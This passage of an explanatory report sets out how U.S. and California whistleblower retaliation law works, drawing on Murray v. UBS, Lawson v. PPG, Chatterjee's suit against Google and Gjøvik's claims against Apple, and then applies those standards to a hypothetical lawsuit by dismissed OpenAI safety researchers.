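Under all of these laws, a company may still dismiss someone who has made a protected disclosure if it has another reason. The employee therefore has to connect the dismissal to her report. Companies rarely admit the connection, so most cases depend on how much each side has to prove and on what a jury can infer from emails, timing and how the company treated her colleagues.

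### What each side has to prove

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) sets out the usual sequence. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which now also covers Anthropic's staff. The trial judge told the jury that Murray had to prove four things:

1. He made a report that the act protects.
2. UBS knew about it.
3. UBS harmed him, in this case by firing him.
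4. The report was a contributing factor in that decision, even if UBS had other reasons as well.

Murray had to show that each of these was more likely than not. UBS could then still win by proving with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired him anyway. That standard requires a claim to be highly probable. Section 1102.6 of California's Labor Code sets the same two stages for lawsuits under section 1102.5, and SB 53 follows the same pattern.

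In a large company, it can be hard to prove that the employer knew about a report, because the executive who approves a dismissal may never have heard of it. Murray's jury asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who had contributed to it, perhaps just by not fighting for him. The judge answered that Murray could win if anyone who knew about his report had affected the decision because of it, according to *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), a later ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. A resentful manager therefore can't protect the company by getting a superior who doesn't know about the report to do the firing. Knowledge can also be hard to prove when a report is anonymous, because the company can say it didn't know who made it.

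The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a jury weighing the company's defence should ask whether the company would have kept an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. UBS was concerned about cases in which a report drives away a client and leaves the whistleblower with no work. The court replied that a company in that position would win if it would also have cut the job had the client left for another reason.

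### The older pretext test and *Lawson v. PPG*

Many California courts used to apply a three-step test from a 1973 discrimination case, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. First, the employee presents a basic case that the employer punished her for a protected act. The employer then gives a legitimate reason and some evidence for it. Finally, the employee must prove that the reason is a pretext.

California's Supreme Court rejected this test for whistleblowers in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022). Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint products in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor, Clarence Moore, had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to colours no customer had asked for. Lowe's would then have to sell the paint at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to an anonymous ethics hotline and told Moore he refused to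 take part. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop. Some months later it fired Lawson, on the recommendation of Moore and Moore's supervisor.

PPG said it fired Lawson for poor performance, and it had evidence. Lawson often missed his sales targets, and he failed to meet the goals of a formal improvement plan. His scores had also fallen on "market walks", where managers watched him work. But Lawson got the highest possible rating on the first walk, the only one Moore didn't attend. Moore also continued to supervise Lawson and oversee these evaluations after the complaints.

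A federal judge applied the 1973 pretext test and ruled for PPG without a trial, because Lawson could not show that his performance problems were a false reason for firing him. On appeal, the judges said the outcome depended on which test applied and asked California's Supreme Court to decide. Kruger explained that the pretext test assumes an employer has one true reason, whereas section 1102.6 allows for several. Lawson could therefore win even if PPG was sincerely unhappy with his work, as long as his complaints had also contributed to his firing. PPG objected that more meritless claims would go to trial. The court answered that employers could still raise their defence before trial, and that anyone who found the standard too low should ask the Legislature to change it.

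The choice of test can decide a case. Suppose a safety researcher has missed several deadlines and has told the attorney general about a dangerous model. Her manager writes that she is behind on everything and that the report was the last straw. Under the pretext test, she may well lose, because the missed deadlines were a real reason. Under the contributing-factor test, the manager's message gets her past the first stage. If the jury then thinks it 60% likely that the company would have fired her for the deadlines alone, she wins, because 60% is well short of "highly probable".

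### Murray's fourteen years

Murray's reports to UBS's clients were supposed to be independent, and securities rules required him to certify that they reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. Schumacher told him to "write what the business line wanted" and recommended that UBS remove him or transfer him to the desk. The desk would not take him, and UBS fired him in February. The bank said that market difficulties and a $2 billion loss on a London trading desk had forced it to cut jobs, including his.

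A jury sided with Murray in 2017, and the court awarded him about $900,000 plus $1.77 million for legal costs. The Second Circuit threw out the verdict in 2022 because the jury had not been required to find "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It held that an employer breaks the law if it treats an employee worse because of a protected report, even without hostility, for example because it believes the employee would be happier in a job without reporting duties. By the same reasoning, a publicly traded AI company could be liable for demoting a researcher over a protected report even if her managers sincerely thought the work was making her miserable.

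The Second Circuit then threw out the verdict again because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. Two of the three appeal judges thought a jury could misread this and hold UBS liable because whistleblowing generally tends to get people fired, or because UBS had consulted a lawyer before firing a whistleblower. They ruled that the report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. The third judge, Myrna Pérez, thought no reasonable juror would make either mistake.

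Most other federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, have accepted the wording that the Second Circuit rejected. On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. An engineer at a listed AI company may therefore find a retaliation case slightly harder to win in New York than in San Francisco.

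A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026, but Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* reports that the two sides settled the following month. Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) says Murray first sued in 2012. The settlement therefore took 14 years, even though the more favourable test applied to his case and a jury had sided with him.

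### Satrajit Chatterjee and Google's chip-design research

Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager at Google, where he evaluated an AI method for arranging the components of a computer chip. Google's researchers announced in April 2020 that the method could produce layouts that were "superhuman" or comparable to human work. *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) alleges that his team's experiments contradicted this. By his account, commercial tools were competitive, and an older technique did as well or better. He feared that the claims would mislead shareholders and a company he calls Company S, which was discussing a $120 million cloud computing deal with Google.

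In November 2020 he sent several senior managers a memo setting out his concerns, and in the emails that followed he wrote of "potential fraud". Google's human resources staff contacted him in February 2021 after a complaint about his conduct. In April he received a written warning that lowered his performance rating, and therefore his pay, and barred him from promotion that year. He continued to object, and wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in June after *Nature* published the research. Google fired him in March 2022.

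In the warning quoted in Chatterjee's complaint, Google accused him of raising concerns in an "unprofessional tone and manner", including "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". Google also said he had called the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire" and had admitted he had no proof of fraud. He denies all of this. Google vice president Zoubin Ghahramani defended the research in April 2022, saying that others had independently replicated it. Chatterjee says that claim is false.

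A jury would need to decide whether he had reasonable cause to believe that Google was breaking the law, but not who was right about chip design. Google could lawfully discipline him for insulting colleagues, but Google also objected in its warning to the fraud accusation itself, which he says the law protected. To defend the warning, Google might have to show that it would have punished him just as severely for his tone alone.

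Google asked the court to throw the case out. In a tentative ruling in July 2023, Judge Frederick Chung refused, finding that the engineer had adequately supported his retaliation claim, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and no verdict is publicly known.

The plaintiff is suing Google over his rating, his pay and his job. He repeatedly states in the complaint that Google's refusal to publish the team's findings is not one of the harmful acts for which he is suing. This suggests that retaliation law may do little for a researcher whose paper the company blocks.

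### Ashley Gjøvik and Apple

Gjøvik was an engineering program manager at Apple who complained in 2021 about sexism, environmental hazards at her office and employee privacy. On 26 August she filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the National Labor Relations Act. A few days later the technology news site The Verge published an article about how Apple treats employees' data. The article included her recording of an internal app that took photos and short videos when it detected a face. She also posted the recording on Twitter.

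Apple contacted her on 9 September about an intellectual property investigation. She offered to take part only by email, and Apple suspended and then fired her. The company said she had disclosed confidential product information and failed to cooperate. She said the recording was part of a legitimate complaint about privacy and that Apple was retaliating for her earlier complaints.

Her retaliation claims have failed so far. The NLRB dismissed her charges about the suspension and firing in September 2025. She also sued Apple in federal court in 2023, without a lawyer. The judge rejected most of that case in 2024, but in February 2025 he allowed a claim that Apple had punished her for an environmental complaint to a California agency. On 24 June 2026 the court gave Apple summary judgment, a ruling made without trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

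But she also got Apple to change its contracts through a separate charge about its policies. In an April 2025 settlement with the NLRB, Apple recognised that its confidentiality agreement does not cover wages, hours and working conditions and does not stop employees from discussing them with the press. A company's secrecy rules can therefore be unlawful or doubtful even if it did not fire a particular person unlawfully.

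### What counts as evidence of motive?

**A short delay** between a report and a dismissal is the easiest evidence to find, but it is often consistent with both retaliation and the employer's stated reason. Apple fired Gjøvik about two weeks after her NLRB charge and about ten days after the recording appeared. The order of events can also be uncertain. The Supreme Court describes Schumacher as recommending Murray's removal shortly after Murray's second report, while Pérez places the recommendation two days before it. Both versions put it after the first report, so the discrepancy did not defeat Murray's claim, but it could easily defeat a claim based on a single report.

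A long delay between a complaint and a dismissal doesn't rule out retaliation. Google fired Chatterjee about 16 months after his memo, but he had made further complaints in between. A company may also wait for a better excuse to fire someone.

**The treatment of comparable colleagues** is usually more informative, because it helps show what the company would have done anyway. Chatterjee alleges that two colleagues who criticised him in the same email discussion weren't disciplined, though one had accused him of undermining people behind their backs. Google could reply that accusing a team of fraud is more serious than accusing a manager of disloyalty. Chatterjee makes the allegation "upon information and belief", which means he believes it but may not know it first-hand. The company holds the disciplinary records, so an employee usually can't make the comparison until a court orders the company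 to hand them over.

When a company changes its explanation for a dismissal, it suggests that the first one was untrue or that the company is looking for one that will work. Murray had received a very strong performance review only a couple of months before Schumacher recommended his removal. That would be strong evidence against a claim that he was bad at his job, but UBS said it was cutting costs, and a bank can lay off good analysts. Eli Collins, the manager who delivered the warning to Chatterjee, had defended him in the earlier email discussion as a "skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling the technology to a partner. Collins may have changed his mind under pressure, or because human resources had found something new.

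An unchanging explanation is only weak evidence of honesty, since a company with good lawyers will choose its wording early and keep to it.

**Departures from procedure** can show that an investigator wanted a particular result. By Chatterjee's account, Google's human resources department never asked him whether he had used the phrases "train wreck" and "tire fire", and never interviewed the person who supposedly heard them. If so, Google punished him on hearsay. But some companies investigate everybody carelessly, so an employee needs to show that her company usually follows its procedures. In Gebru's case, Google's staff disputed that Google usually did.

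**Internal messages** are the best evidence when they state a reason. Schumacher recommended in an email that Murray "be removed from [UBS's] head count", but the part the courts quote doesn't mention Murray's reports, so the jury still had to infer the connection. Messages can also mislead, because managers joke and exaggerate, lawyers choose which lines to quote, and people who expect a lawsuit may discuss the real reason on the phone. Murray had the email, a good performance review and a dismissal soon after his reports, and the trial judge still called his case one of the closest she had seen.

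### Why a dismissed complaint proves little

According to LawAI, most industry-specific federal whistleblower laws let employees either sue or complain to OSHA, the workplace safety agency within the Department of Labor. A complaint can end in dismissal, withdrawal, settlement or a finding that it has merit. The department dismissed most of the early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, and not all of the others succeeded, because some were settled or withdrawn.

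Most of those employees may still have suffered retaliation. Many lost because of whom they worked for, and an agency can also dismiss a complaint because the employee filed it too late, reported to the wrong person or described a danger that broke no law. In these situations, the agency does not need to decide why the company fired the employee. A product engineer could lose this way even if his company openly fired him for warning a journalist about a dangerous model.

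Even when an agency looks at the motive, it may dismiss a complaint only because the employee could not prove her case with the documents she had. Settlements and withdrawals are just as ambiguous. A company may pay a modest sum to end a weak claim, and an employee may drop a strong one because she has found a new job or run out of money. The department's records show no final decision on Murray's complaint within 180 days, which would have looked like a failure, but a jury later agreed with him.

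The figures are better evidence of what an employee can expect from the process than of how often companies retaliate. They would be more useful if agencies reported separately how many complaints they reject on technical grounds and how many they reject after examining the employer's reasons.

### The OpenAI dismissals as a test case

Suppose that Korbak, Balesni and Wang sued OpenAI under California law. The table lists what would help each side.

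| What the court must decide | Would help the researchers | Would help OpenAI | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they make a protected report? | A message telling a manager about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the safety framework | Evidence that they had only disagreed in general terms, or warned only METR | No such message |
| Did OpenAI know? | Proof that someone who influenced the dismissals had seen the report | Proof that the people who decided had never heard of it | Not who made the decision |
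| Did it harm them? | The dismissals | Nothing | Both sides agree |
| Did the report contribute? | Messages linking it to the dismissals, or colleagues who kept their jobs after similar breaches | Dismissals of other staff for the same conduct | Neither messages nor comparisons |
| Would OpenAI have dismissed them anyway? | Rules that were vague, or that OpenAI wrote after the events | Clear written rules from before the events, and proof of serious breaches | OpenAI's statement that the rules were clear, but not the rules |

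Among the known facts, the timing and the lack of a written reason help the researchers' case. OpenAI's explanation has been consistent, which helps the company, and Balesni and Wang concede facts that also help it.

Korbak's own account could also make his case harder. A jury could believe that OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR and still conclude that the law allows this reason. If he had also warned a manager about a danger, and the warning had contributed to the decision, the jury would have to consider whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for the same communication with METR if he had never given the warning. If OpenAI would probably have kept him, Korbak should win.

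For Wang, the most useful comparison would be with an employee outside the safety teams who opened a private email by accident and reported it within minutes. If OpenAI had given that person only a reminder, its explanation for her dismissal would look weak. She would still need to show that a protected report was part of the real reason, because a dismissal can be harsh and inconsistent without being retaliation.

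Balesni's case would depend more on documents. If he emailed executives that a new design could make models dangerously hard to monitor, the email might be both his protected report and what first led the company to suspect him of a leak. OpenAI could lawfully investigate the leak, but it would have trouble defending itself if it had suspected him mainly because he had complained.

### Who should investigate?

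A company's own staff can start investigating at once, and they have access to the messages and the people involved. They can also fix the underlying problem. PPG's internal inquiry ended the paint scheme but left Moore in charge of the man who had complained about him. Internal investigators work for the executives whose decisions they examine, and they may not understand the subject. Chatterjee argues that Google's human resources staff had no training to judge whether a claim about chip design was fraudulent, and says they never asked him about it.

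An outside law firm doesn't report to the manager under suspicion, and it may have more experience of such cases. However, the company chooses the firm, pays it and sets its questions. If the company asks only whether an employee broke the confidentiality rules, the firm may answer yes without finding out whether other employees broke the same rules and kept their jobs. The company can also usually keep the report secret, because the law protects communications between lawyers and their clients. If it publishes only a favourable summary, outsiders can't check how the firm reached its conclusions.

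A public agency has no stake in the company's reputation, and its findings can have legal consequences, but it is slow. The NLRB took about four years to dismiss Gjøvik's retaliation charges, and by then most witnesses would have forgotten the details. A labour agency may also have nobody who can tell whether a document about an AI model revealed the model's design.

Courts are best equipped to establish the facts, because they can order a company to produce its records and make witnesses answer under oath. Chatterjee's lawyers say Google admitted, in a sworn declaration in his case, that it disciplined and fired him for raising concerns about fraud. This is their reading, and Google might say it punished him for making a baseless accusation. Still, Google probably would not have explained itself in such detail to a reporter. But most people can't afford years of litigation, and a settlement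 can end the case before anyone decides what happened.

OpenAI's board could get a reasonably credible answer within months by hiring a law firm that the three researchers also accepted. The firm would need access to internal messages, the written rules and records of how OpenAI had treated other breaches, and the researchers should be able to name witnesses. The board would also have to promise in advance to publish the findings, whichever side they favoured, with technical secrets removed.
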